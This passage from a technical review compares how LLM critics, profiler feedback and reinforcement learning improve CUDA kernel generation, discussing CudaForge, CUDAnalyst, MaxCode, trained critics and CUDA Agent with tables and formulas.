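SpecGen is designed to get more working kernels out of each iteration. While the model is still reasoning about its next program, the system repeatedly copies the reasoning so far and prompts the model to quickly write a program from it. The system tests these programs immediately, and if one is faster than the average of the earlier kernels, it stops the reasoning and moves on to the next iteration. Over 100 iterations, the average number of profiled kernels rose from 36.3 to 70.3 for GLM-5.1 and from 40.7 to 66.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

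With the same budget of time and tokens, SpecGen's final kernels were 1.24 to 1.91 times as fast as those from three other systems, including CudaForge. The additional profiling may have helped, but SpecGen also tries more programs and finishes each iteration sooner. Guo and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the profiling.

CudaForge's full system wasted fewer rounds on broken code than the optimisation-only version, so it should have produced much faster kernels if gating were a serious constraint. The difference in speed seems to have been about 5% at most, possibly because o3 often found a working kernel early enough to leave several rounds for optimisation.

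Optimisation can also create new bugs. Ouyang and colleagues added worked examples of fusion, tiling and other techniques to the KernelBench prompt. The share of tasks with a correct and faster kernel fell, because the models attempted more aggressive changes and broke more programs. Still, on 77% of the Level 1 matrix multiplications, o1 used tiling and beat its own earlier kernel, though not PyTorch.

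*ECCO* (Waghjale, Veerendranath and Wang, 2024) had already found this trade-off between speed and correctness in ordinary Python. Models were given slow but correct solutions to programming-contest problems and asked for faster ones. GPT-4o sped the programs up by a factor of 1.64, but only 66.6% of its rewrites still passed the tests. DeepSeekCoder, a much smaller model, achieved a factor of 2.11, but only 29.8% of its rewrites still passed. In a loop, correctness feedback may help the Coder keep a good idea by fixing its faulty implementation.

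### Why rerunning the whole loop can mislead

The CudaForge test removes one kind of feedback and runs the entire loop again. Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* that this method can't isolate the effect of the missing feedback. A model's output varies between runs, and every round builds on earlier ones. One run might fuse two operations in round 2 while another changes the tile size. By round 10 the two runs are improving very different kernels, and the gap in final speed partly reflects that early chance difference, an effect Chong and colleagues call drift.

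Their tool, CUDAnalyst, removes drift by keeping the programs fixed. They run one full search and save the programs from each generation, or stage of rewriting. They then have a model improve each saved program once with each combination of feedback. The starting program, reference examples and prompt settings stay the same, and the new versions never feed into a later generation. Any consistent difference must therefore come from the feedback.

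CUDAnalyst can supply reports from three tools:

- **The debugger** checks the code for common mistakes and detects illegal memory accesses and conflicts between threads while the kernel runs.
- **The analyser** examines the structure of the loops in the code.
- **The profiler** collects measurements with Nsight Compute.

A planning model turns the available reports into a plan for the Coder, which is essentially what a Judge does. The debugger's reports are a form of correctness feedback, the profiler's metrics support optimisation feedback, and the analyser's reports could serve either purpose.

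To measure what each tool contributes, Chong and colleagues treat the tools as players in a cooperative game. Let $v(S)$ be the success rate when the planner has the set of tools $S$. The Banzhaf value of tool $i$, out of $n$ tools, is the average change in success from adding it to every possible combination of the others:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

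Here $N$ is the full set of tools. For two tools $i$ and $j$, an interaction term measures whether they do better together than their separate effects would predict:

$$\sigma_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

A positive value means the tools complement each other. A negative value means they overlap or interfere.

Take an invented case with two kinds of feedback. The success rate is 0.20 with neither, 0.50 with correctness feedback, 0.25 with optimisation feedback and 0.70 with both. The contributions are

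$$\phi_{\text{corr}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.50 - 0.20) + (0.70 - 0.25)\bigr] = 0.375$$

$$\phi_{\text{opt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.25 - 0.20) + (0.70 - 0.50)\bigr] = 0.125$$

and the interaction is $0.70 - 0.50 - 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.15$. The result of an ordinary ablation would depend on where it started. Adding optimisation feedback to the bare loop raises success by only 0.05, whereas removing it from the full system lowers success by 0.20. The Banzhaf value averages the two, and the interaction term is the difference between them.

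The same arithmetic gives a rough answer for CudaForge if self-refinement, which had a fast₁ of 55.2%, stands in for the missing version with no Judge feedback. Correctness feedback alone then adds 5.6 percentage points, and optimisation feedback alone adds 10.0. The interaction is only 2.4 points, or six tasks. This suggests that each kind of feedback helps without the other and that combining them adds a little more. However, self-refinement is an imperfect stand-in because the Coder reads the test results and hardware feedback itself.

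### What the frozen programs revealed

In the main experiment, GLM-4.5-Air wrote the saved programs, which were kernels from PolyBench-ACC, a standard collection of numerical routines. Four other models then rewrote them. Chong and colleagues class DeepSeek-V3.2 (with reasoning off) and Qwen3-Coder-30B as weaker, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B as stronger. Each model had up to five attempts per program, and the team repeated the procedure ten times. They counted how often at least one attempt compiled, passed the tests or beat the official version.

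One control shows that the content of the feedback mattered. All four models did worse when the planner received a report on a different program from the same generation instead of the actual kernel, even though the prompt was similar in length and full of plausible technical details. Asking for a plan without any feedback also lowered the success rate.

Chong and colleagues report that the tools' contributions were small and erratic in the first few generations. The analyser mainly helped programs compile, and the profiler became more important for speed in later generations. The debugger contributed little on its own but was useful in combination with the other tools. Interactions between the tools also grew over the generations. The team attributes this to later programs having problems that no single tool can diagnose.

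The detailed results are much more mixed than this summary. For DeepSeek-R1, the debugger helped most with passing the tests, contributing 0.09 to 0.15 in the last three generations. The analyser lowered R1's pass rate in seven of the eight generations, perhaps because R1 could already work out the loop structure itself. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, no tool had any effect on compilation after generation 3 or on speed after generation 4.

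The oddest result was with DeepSeek-V3.2, where the profiler made the largest contribution to passing the tests in six of the eight generations, reaching 0.32 in generation 5. Profiler metrics don't usually explain wrong answers, but they describe how a kernel launches its threads and uses memory, so they may occasionally expose a bug or may lead the planner to propose a cleaner rewrite. Either way, correctness feedback and optimisation feedback are less separate in practice than they are in CudaForge's two modes.

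Some of the variation is probably noise. For DeepSeek-R1's speed, the three-way interaction went from −0.20 to 0.60 and then to −0.30 in consecutive generations, and there is no obvious reason why combining the tools would hurt, then help, then hurt again. The exact sizes also depend on the method. For three tools, Chong and colleagues subtract a third of the three-way interaction from each pairwise one. Several of the contributions they published match the Shapley value, a related average that gives unequal weight to different combinations, better than they match the Banzhaf formula. The two averages are identical when there are only two kinds of feedback.

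Which feedback helps also depends on the state of the program. In a repeat of the test, DeepSeek-V3.2 revised programs that other models had written. Combining the tools mainly improved correctness when the programs came from weaker models, and mainly improved speed when they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because a program that already works has little to gain from a debugger.

Chong and colleagues also gave the weaker models plans written by the stronger ones. The weaker models succeeded more often with these plans than with their own, and the gain was larger when both models came from the same family, such as DeepSeek-R1 guiding DeepSeek-V3.2. Occasionally DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than the model that wrote its plan, mainly because more of its programs passed the tests. The team suggests that it followed the plans cautiously while the stronger models took more risks for speed. In general,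 though, the weaker models still did worse than the models that wrote their plans, so better plans didn't fully make up for their weaknesses as Coders.

### What freezing leaves out

The frozen test measures only how feedback affects the next program. This seriously limits its use for comparing correctness feedback with optimisation feedback, because gating works over several rounds. Suppose a debugger report leads to a repair in generation 3, and profiler metrics from the repaired kernel then lead to a version twice as fast in generation 4. CUDAnalyst credits the debugger with the program that passes its tests, but not with the later speedup. Chong and colleagues present their results as immediate effects, and designers should use them as such.

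A test of the whole loop includes these delayed benefits, which matter to anyone deciding what to build. Drift makes such a test noisy, but repeating it or using many tasks partly averages out the noise. CudaForge's comparison on 250 tasks is therefore much less vulnerable to drift than ForgeKernel's single runs on three kernels. The two methods measure different things, and using both on the same loop would give the best evidence.

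### Earlier comparisons of execution results and profiles

Before anyone built a separate Judge for kernels, Waghjale and colleagues compared three ways of refining a Python program. In the first, the model criticised its own code in plain language without running it. In the second, the model received the raw results of running the program, either error messages if it failed or the time and memory used if it succeeded. In the third, the model wrote a critique based on those results. They found that execution results often helped keep programs correct, while plain-language feedback did more for efficiency.

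*ECCO* varied whether the model got measurements, an interpretation or both. This resembles the division between correctness and optimisation feedback but doesn't test it, because the execution results included information about both errors and speed, and the critiques could too. *EffiPair* (2026) reran all three of *ECCO*'s methods as baselines for a newer system that makes code more efficient.

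Ouyang and colleagues came closer to separating the two kinds of feedback in KernelBench's refinement experiments. They gave three models ten rounds of self-refinement under three conditions. In the simplest, the model received only its previous program. The next added execution results, and the last also added a profile from PyTorch. The figures are fast₁ against PyTorch's eager mode:

| Coder and level | Previous program only | Plus execution results | Plus execution results and profile |
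|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Level 1 | 18% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Level 2 | 44% | 62% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Level 3 | 4% | 12% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Level 1 | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Level 2 | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Level 3 | 14% | 22% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Level 1 | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Level 2 | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Level 3 | 0% | 8% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the three, benefited from both additions at every level. Execution results gave it the larger gains, 8 to 23 percentage points, and the profile added another 2 to 10. For the other two models, the profile helped in three cases and hurt in three. Many of these changes are small (2 points on Level 3 is a single task), but the pattern suggests that a Coder needs some skill to use a profile.

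The experiment still can't show what each kind of feedback does alone. Once a kernel passed, the execution results included its running time, so the middle condition gave the Coder a basic form of optimisation feedback. Ouyang and colleagues never tried the profile without the execution results. The PyTorch profiler shows how long each operation takes, but not why, so a Judge reading Nsight Compute metrics has far more information.

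Ouyang and colleagues' analysis of the remaining failures helps show where correctness feedback needs a Judge. After ten rounds, DeepSeek-R1 had a working kernel for more than 90% of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks. Almost all the remaining kernels ran without crashing but gave wrong outputs. They suggest that the feedback was the problem, because a compiler error identifies the faulty line, while a failed output comparison shows only that the numbers differ.

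Research on ordinary programming supports this explanation. In *PROBE* (2026), feedback raised models' solve rates by an average of 5 percentage points. The largest gain was in Rust, whose compiler gives unusually detailed error messages, although Rust also had the most compilation errors to fix. A Judge that explains errors should therefore help most when the error message is vague, as it was for the mismatched outputs in CudaForge's cross-entropy example.

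### Separate tests in one evolutionary system

Lange and colleagues tested help with correctness and speed at different stages of the same system. The system first translates a PyTorch program into a working kernel. If an attempt fails, one model call summarises the error message and the Coder tries again. On KernelBench Levels 1 and 2, this produced more correct translations than independent attempts using the same amount of computation. This stage ignored speed, so the result is fairly clean evidence that correctness feedback helps on its own.

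The system then tries to make the working kernel faster. In each generation, several models propose eight new kernels, three checking models vote on them, and only the best four go to the GPU. Across eight operations, this raised the share of valid kernels in forward passes (the calculations a network uses to produce its output) from 55–70% to 80–85%.

Much of that improvement comes from filtering. The checkers discard proposals that look broken, so a larger share of the remaining ones will be valid even if the Coder doesn't improve. Filtering also helps the Coder indirectly, because the system shows it up to five earlier correct kernels as examples, and a better filter supplies more of them. Because the checkers only vote, the test gives little evidence on whether a Judge's explanations help.

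In a separate ablation on four tasks, Lange and colleagues compared the system with and without a model's summaries of profiling data. The summaries led to more targeted changes and faster kernels. They drew on PyTorch's profiler, Nsight Compute and Clang-tidy, a tool that warns about likely mistakes in code, so they also contained some correctness feedback. The team tested the checkers and the summaries separately and did not report results for all four combinations of the two, so it is unclear whether better filtering makes the summaries more useful.

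## Whether the critic should be separate from the coder

A Coder could read its own test results and profiler metrics and work out what to change without a Judge. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having o3 refine its own kernels for ten rounds, with hardware feedback but no Judge. It solved 90.8% of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a mean speedup of 1.107×. CudaForge, with o3 as both Coder and Judge, solved 97.6%, with a mean speedup of 1.677×. The median speedup rose much less, from 1.012× to 1.107×.

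Because o3 played both roles, the gain can't come from a second model's knowledge. The test compares separate calls and prompts, but the two setups also differ in other ways. The Judge adds a call before each revision, so ten rounds of CudaForge take 19 calls, while self-refinement takes ten if o3 diagnoses and rewrites in one reply. The Judge's prompt also requires o3 to choose one bottleneck and one fix. The appendix of CudaForge's prompts doesn't include a self-refinement prompt for rounds after the first, so the self-refining o3 may have been free to change many things at once. In CudaForge, only the Judge reads the profiler metrics, while the self-refining o3 had to both interpret them and write the code.

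A simple control would have been to have the self-refining o3 fill in the Judge's three short fields before rewriting the kernel. If that had closed most of the gap, the benefit would come from the structure the prompt imposes rather than from the second call.

The self-refining o3 seems to have gained very little from its hardware feedback. Of its 227 correct kernels, 61% were faster than PyTorch, the same share as for the version of CudaForge whose Judge gave only correctness feedback. Zhang and colleagues would attribute this to the difficulty of writing and evaluating at once. A weak prompt would explain it equally well, and DeepSeek-R1 did benefit from reading profiles of its own kernels in the KernelBench experiments.

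### The same model as critic in MaxCode

Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *MaxCode*, also used one model for both roles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and came closer to matching the budgets. They started from an existing search method, CUDA-LLM, which writes eight candidate programs, continues from the fastest correct one and repeats this for eight steps. The comparison with independent attempts therefore allowed 64 programs per task. The test covered KernelBench and PIE, a collection of slow C++ solutions to programming-contest problems. These are the medians, across tasks, of the best speedup found:

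| Method | KernelBench Level 1 | KernelBench Level 2 | PIE (C++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 independent attempts | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| CUDA-LLM search | 2.49 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| CUDA-LLM search with MaxCode | 3.17 | 1.61 | 1.74 |

MaxCode's critic reads a program, its test results and its running time, then describes likely bugs and bottlenecks and suggests changes. It had no Nsight Compute metrics for the kernels, so it inferred bottlenecks mostly from the code. The 27% improvement on Level 1 suggests that a written diagnosis can help even without a profiler.

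However, the critique was only one of MaxCode's three additions. The other two show the Coder the full history of earlier programs and results, and remind it of the best program so far. Ou and colleagues tried every combination. History plus critiques gave the highest median on Level 1 and PIE, and all three together gave the highest on Level 2. Any one addition alone helped less, and sometimes made the results slightly worse. The better results with history conflict with CudaForge's rule against keeping one.

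The critic also had an advantage unrelated to separation. Ou and colleagues wrote critiques with Claude's extended thinking mode, which lets the model reason at length before answering, but they don't mention using it for the Coder. The critiques also required extra calls on top of the 64 programs. When they added critiques to a method that revises each program only once, the median speedup stayed at 1.00 on both KernelBench levels.

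### Swapping in other models

Zhang and colleagues also kept o3 in one role and gave the other role to a different model. They used their sample of 25 tasks:

| Coder | Judge | Correctness rate | Median speedup | Mean speedup | fast₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 100% | 1.322 | 1.767 | 84% |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 100% | 1.131 | 2.114 | 96% |
| o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 1.265 | 1.829 | 84% |
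| o3 | gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 1.226 | 1.364 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | o3 | 100% | 1.125 | 1.896 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 | 88% | 1.052 | 1.398 | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | o3 | 96% | 1.080 | 1.653 | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | o3 | 84% | 0.965 | 0.790 | 44% |

With GPT-5 as the Judge, the mean speedup rose from 1.767 to 2.114 but the median fell from 1.322 to 1.131. A few very large speedups raised the mean. The 13 kernels with the smallest speedups reached at most 1.131, and the next six reached at most 1.561 (the 75th percentile), so the remaining six must have averaged at least 4.8. The same calculation for the o3 Judge gives a minimum average of 2.8 for the top six.

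This is too little evidence to call GPT-5 the better Judge. The gap in means adds up to about 8.7 across the sample, so one exceptional kernel could account for it. The rise in fast₁ from 84% to 96% is a difference of three tasks, and each pair of models has only one set of results.

The sample is more informative about the Coder. When o3 wrote the code, it produced a correct kernel on every task with all four Judges. When o3 was the Judge, three of the four replacement Coders failed on at least one task, and all four had a lower median than any pair with o3 as the Coder. QwQ beat PyTorch on only 11 tasks, compared with 21 for o3, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. QwQ's mean of 0.790 also contradicts the claim by Zhang and colleagues that every combination achieved strong results.

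The swaps can't show how much any of these Coders gained from having a Judge. QwQ might have done far worse without o3's advice. The table also has no row with GPT-5 in both roles, and GPT-5 might have done as well alone as it did advising o3.

### Feedback from a stronger model or a person

In 2023, when self-repair was new, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues) tested how much the quality of the feedback matters. Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 attempted Python puzzles. If a program failed its tests, the model explained what was wrong and wrote a repair.

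The models often gained little from their own explanations. When a stronger model wrote the explanations instead (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for Code Llama, and GPT-4 for GPT-3.5), the weaker Coder in every case solved more puzzles than it did with its own explanations or with the same number of fresh attempts. In a small study with human programmers, 33.3% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests with its own explanations, compared with 52.6% with human ones.

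Olausson and colleagues concluded that self-repair was limited by the models' ability to explain their own mistakes. The comparison has a small confound, because a model working alone wrote its explanation and repair in one reply, while the stronger model's explanation came from a separate call. That separation could account for some of the gain, though probably not much of the human result. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones are much better at debugging. The study supports using a critic that knows more than the Coder, whereas CudaForge by default uses the same model for both roles.

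### Training a critic

Training can also give a critic an advantage. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found in mathematics that training a critic to imitate good critiques teaches it to spot wrong answers but doesn't make its advice much more useful. Training Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model raised its accuracy at judging whether a solution was right from 51.8% to 80.6%. Yet when the original model revised its solutions using the trained critic's advice, it got 15.0% of competition problems right, compared with 14.5% using its own criticism.

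Tang and colleagues therefore rewarded the critic for what happened on the next attempt. Let $c$ be 1 if the first solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat{c}$ be the critic's verdict. The solver then uses the critic's advice to write $m$ new solutions $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and $a$ is the correct answer. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\hat{c} = c] + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[c = \hat{c} = 0] \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[y_i = a]$$

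The first term rewards a correct verdict. The second rewards useful advice, but only if the solution was wrong and the critic rejected it. With $\lambda = 1$ and eight revisions, a critic that rejects a wrong solution receives 1.75 if six of the revisions are correct and 1 if none are. A critic that approves the wrong solution receives 0. Training updates only the critic's weights. Generating eight revisions for every critique takes a lot of compute, so the team trained the critic with $\lambda = 0$ for 600 steps, then with $\lambda = 1$ for another 300.

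On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the Qwen solver's success rate rose from 14.4% to 21.2% after one round of criticism and revision. Most of this gain came from the critic learning to give better verdicts, since a critic trained for the same number of steps with $\lambda = 0$ throughout reached 19.6%. Rewarding useful advice added the remaining 1.6 points, and it added 1.3 and 2.1 points on two other sets of problems. With a stronger solver, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rewarding useful advice added 1.2 points on the AIME and slightly lowered the other two scores.

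Tang and colleagues also tested their critics, trained only on mathematics, on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The stronger solver's score rose from 51.0% to 54.1% with a trained critic, compared with 52.4% when it criticised itself. A similar reward for kernels could use the next program's measured speedup instead of the answer key.

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics for coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps. Training never changed the agents' weights, so it needs less compute, and one critic can serve several agents, including closed models. The critics were 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They first learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, which pointed out an error and suggested a general direction but left the commands and code to the agent. The critics were not rewarded for how well the agent's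 next attempt went.

Imitation again fell short. In a sample of 132 critiques, 67% of Opus's gave guidance that was both correct and specific, against 29% of the student's. The team therefore added a second stage for the 4-billion critic. It wrote ten critiques at each point, and a language model chose the best and worst. Training then maximised

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(f_c \mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_c \mid z)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(f_r \mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_r \mid z)}\right)$$

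Here $z$ is the agent's work so far, $f_c$ is the chosen critique and $f_r$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the critic gives to a critique, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The formula rewards the critic for raising the probability of the chosen critique relative to the rejected one. Which critique counts as chosen depends on another model's opinion, not on whether the agent went on to succeed.

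The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from Python projects. The critic gave advice every five or ten steps. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent solved:

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4-billion critic | Best trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
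| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 37.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 29.4 |

Small trained critics helped agents many times their size. An untrained critic usually had little effect, and it made gpt-oss-120b worse, so adding a second model isn't enough by itself.

Some of the gain came from submitting more answers within the step limit. GLM-4.7-Flash did so on only 36% of tasks without a critic, but on 83% with the best trained critic, whose feedback includes a reminder to submit when time is running out. But o3-mini already submitted on 99% of tasks and still gained 10.4 points, so the advice itself must have helped too. The benefit was smaller outside Python, at 2 points for each of two agents on 300 tasks in other languages.

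### When the critic writes the code

Gandhi and colleagues also used Opus itself as the critic. It raised Qwen3-32B's score from 8.8% to 26.8% with general guidance and to 40.6% with detailed advice.

They then checked where the code in the final answers came from. In a sample of 50 tasks with detailed advice every five steps, the agent copied more than 30% of its submitted lines from the critic on 23 tasks. The team calls this "backseat driving". With general guidance, it happened on one task. When Opus gave a single correct fix, the agent copied it, but when Opus listed several options, the agent tended to pick the wrong one.

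So a strong critic may do well because it is the better programmer and is effectively solving the task itself. The same doubt applies to GPT-4's help for weaker models in 2023 and to GPT-5 as CudaForge's Judge, although CudaForge's word limits leave the Judge little room to write finished code. This may not matter to someone who just wants the best program, but if the critic can write the fix, the obvious alternative is to make it the Coder.

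### Whether the coder can carry out the advice

If the critic leaves the work to the Coder, then the Coder has to be able to do what the critic recommends. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on writing tasks, such as stories and reports, by changing the size of one model at a time. In one comparison, the same writer revised the same draft with advice from a smaller or a larger critic. In the other, a smaller and a larger writer revised the same draft using the same critique. Language models scored the results on a ten-point scale, averaged over 1,000 tasks:

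| Change | Quality of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic from 8 to 32 billion, Qwen3-8B revising | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Critic from 8 to 70 billion, Llama-3.1-8B revising | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Writer from 8 to 32 billion, same Qwen critique | none | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Writer from 8 to 70 billion, same Llama critique | none | +1.09 | +0.32 |

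Larger critics wrote better critiques, but these helped the same writer only slightly. Larger writers benefited much more from the same advice. In one case, the smaller critic suggested adding a rival character and a stronger mentor to a martial-arts story, and the writer, Qwen3-8B, added both. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending. Its critique scored higher, but the writer made only scattered parts of the proposed changes.

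Kim and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for a particular writer model. A judging model rewarded the critic if its critique identified a real weakness, the writer followed it and that aspect of the text improved. On a 100-point scale, one revision with this critic's advice improved Qwen3-8B's texts by 2.78 points, against 1.49 with advice from gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model without this training. Revising with no critique improved them by 0.97 points, and revising with critiques meant for other texts by 0.55. About a third of the improvement with the trained critic could therefore be had by revising without advice.

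On one task, CudaForge's Judge also got better results with a simple suggestion than with an elaborate redesign. Chong and colleagues found that stronger models' plans helped weaker Coders more when both came from the same model family. A Judge for QwQ should perhaps give different advice from a Judge for o3, even about the same kernel.

The finding that larger critics add little probably doesn't carry over to code, though. Opus was a far better critic for Qwen3-32B than the small trained models, even without supplying code. A program often fails for a definite reason, so a critic that finds it can give valuable feedback, whereas a story can improve in many ways.

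### Training one model to do everything

The main alternative to a Judge is a Coder that interprets the measurements itself. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a single model to do this. They started with ByteDance's Seed1.6 and gave it a command line, a compiler, tests and a profiling script. The model decides when to profile, what to change and when to stop, over as many as 200 turns.

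The team trained it with reinforcement learning on 6,000 synthetic tasks. A program received a reward of −1 if it was wrong, 1 if it was correct, 2 if it was also more than 5% faster than PyTorch's eager mode, and 3 if it beat torch.compile by that margin too. Using the raw speedup as the reward worked much worse, which the team attributes to outliers and to some kernels being far easier to speed up than others. The training also used a "critic", which in reinforcement learning is a network that predicts future reward. It doesn't write advice and isn't used after training.

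Dai and colleagues ran other models in the same single-agent loop on KernelBench:

| Model | Correctness rate | Faster than eager mode | Faster than torch.compile | Geometric mean speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, before training | 74.0% | 43.6% | 27.2% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 90.4% | 66.4% | 1.46 |
| CUDA Agent | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

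Training turned a model that usually lost to torch.compile into one that almost always beat it. A version trained to write each kernel in one go, without execution feedback, stayed at 0.69. This is strong evidence against the claim that one model can't both write and critique code well. It also weakens Zhang and colleagues' complaint that reinforcement learning produces "blind exploration", which was fair for a model given only its running times.

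CUDA Agent's 2.11 can't be compared directly with CudaForge's 1.68, because the two figures use different averages and baselines and seem to treat failed tasks differently. The share of tasks faster than eager mode is easier to compare, at 98.4% for CUDA Agent and 70.8% for CudaForge. But CUDA Agent used a different GPU and had 200 turns, while CudaForge had ten rounds. Opus 4.5 reached 90.4% in CUDA Agent's loop with no special training for kernels and no Judge, so a newer model and a longer run probably explain much of the gap.

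These results don't show that a Judge would be useless to CUDA Agent either. Dai and colleagues regard systems like CudaForge as compatible with their model, but their main experiments don't combine the two. Training also needs access to the model's weights and a lot of hardware, whereas a Judge needs only a prompt. Dai and colleagues used a pool of 128 GPUs for testing and profiling, and their first attempt collapsed after 17 training steps.

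Learning to judge code may make a model better at writing it. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, but replaced 20% of them with exercises in deciding whether someone else's solution was correct. The model scored 59.0% on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than one trained only on writing solutions. The exercises rewarded correct verdicts rather than useful advice, but the result suggests that judging and writing code overlap more than advocates of a separate critic assume.

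Some systems combine the approaches. StitchCUDA keeps a separate Verifier but trains its Coder in two skills, writing a program from a task description and improving one in response to feedback. The training addresses the problem of advice that the Coder can't carry out. Li and colleagues report a speedup of about 1.72 times over a multi-agent baseline, which matches StitchCUDA's lead over CudaForge on whole networks. Both of those systems have a critic, so the result is better evidence about planning and training than about separating the critic from the coder.

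In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), the Coder reads compiler errors, failed test cases and the measured speedup directly, for up to five revisions. A second model, Qwen3-32B, only summarises what changed in the previous turn, to keep the prompt short.

### What else the same budget could buy

A critic uses computation that could go to more attempts. Olausson and colleagues counted every program a model wrote, including repairs, and compared self-repair with the same number of independent attempts. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, it solved 1.05 times as many of the harder puzzles as it did with independent attempts. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many. The overall trends were the same when they counted all the text the models generated, including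 explanations. Repair was a better use of computation than independent attempts mainly when the model had several different programs to start from.

Gandhi and colleagues measured cost in dollars, including the cost of the critic. With the trained 8-billion-parameter critic, Qwen3-Next-80B solved 25.2% of tasks at about $0.03 each, compared with 20.0% at $0.08 when working alone. The critic lowered the total cost because the agent needed fewer steps. But using Opus as the critic for Qwen3-32B raised the cost per task from $0.05 to $0.28.

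For that money, Qwen3-32B could have attempted each task five times. The extra attempts would be of limited help on SWE-bench, because the tests are hidden and the agent would have to guess which of its five answers was right. A kernel loop doesn't have to guess, so extra attempts are worth more there, and a Judge has to improve the Coder's programs by more to justify its cost.

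## When further rounds help and when they stall

Zhang and colleagues normally stop CudaForge after ten rounds to limit its cost, but they also ran it for 30 rounds on their sample of 25 tasks. The mean speedup rose quickly until round ten, then more slowly, from about 1.77 to 2.27 at round 30. The number of tasks on which CudaForge beat PyTorch rose from 21 to 23.

The typical task gained nothing from the extra rounds, with a median speedup of 1.322 after ten rounds and 1.317 after 30. The 75th percentile rose only from 1.736 to 1.777. The rise in the mean corresponds to a total speedup gain of about 12 summed over the 25 tasks, and most of it probably came from the six fastest kernels.

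Zhang and colleagues suggest that CudaForge was approaching its performance ceiling, but that ceiling may be set by the refinement loop rather than the hardware. KernelPro could write up to 900 programs per task and reached a geometric mean speedup of 2.42 on Level 1, compared with CudaForge's arithmetic mean of 1.45. Only part of that gap is due to the longer search, because KernelPro also used a newer model, a different GPU and a looser accuracy test.

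Hard kernels can also need more than ten rounds to outperform the original. When Gai and colleagues ran KernelPro on the expert-tuned kernel from a production training system, its first version ran at 0.07 times the speed of the original. It reached 0.78 at iteration 8 and 0.97 at iteration 14, passed the original at iteration 16 and finished at 1.23 two iterations later.

In a later comparison by Wang and colleagues, AutoProfiler's speedup rose from 1.629× after one round to 2.112× after seven, or about 4% per round. CudaForge completed four rounds in a similar time and reached 1.846×. AutoProfiler's simpler rounds were quicker, but the comparison doesn't show that each one improved speedup more than a CudaForge round did.

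### Why the best result so far never falls

Most of these curves plot the best program found so far. If $s_t$ is the speedup of the program from round $t$, counted as zero if the program fails, the best result after that round is

$$b_t = \max(b_{t-1},\, s_t)$$

This number can't fall, however bad the new programs are, and it would rise even with no useful feedback. Suppose a model made 30 unrelated attempts, each equally likely to be the fastest. The chance that attempt $t$ beats all the earlier ones is $1/t$, so the first ten attempts would set about 2.9 records on average and the next 20 only about 1.1. The resulting curve climbs quickly and then flattens, much like CudaForge's.

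Under the formula, no task's best speedup can fall, so the median across the same tasks can't fall either. CudaForge's median did fall slightly in the 30-round result, so the two sets of figures must come from separate runs or separate timings, and some of the rise in the mean may be luck.

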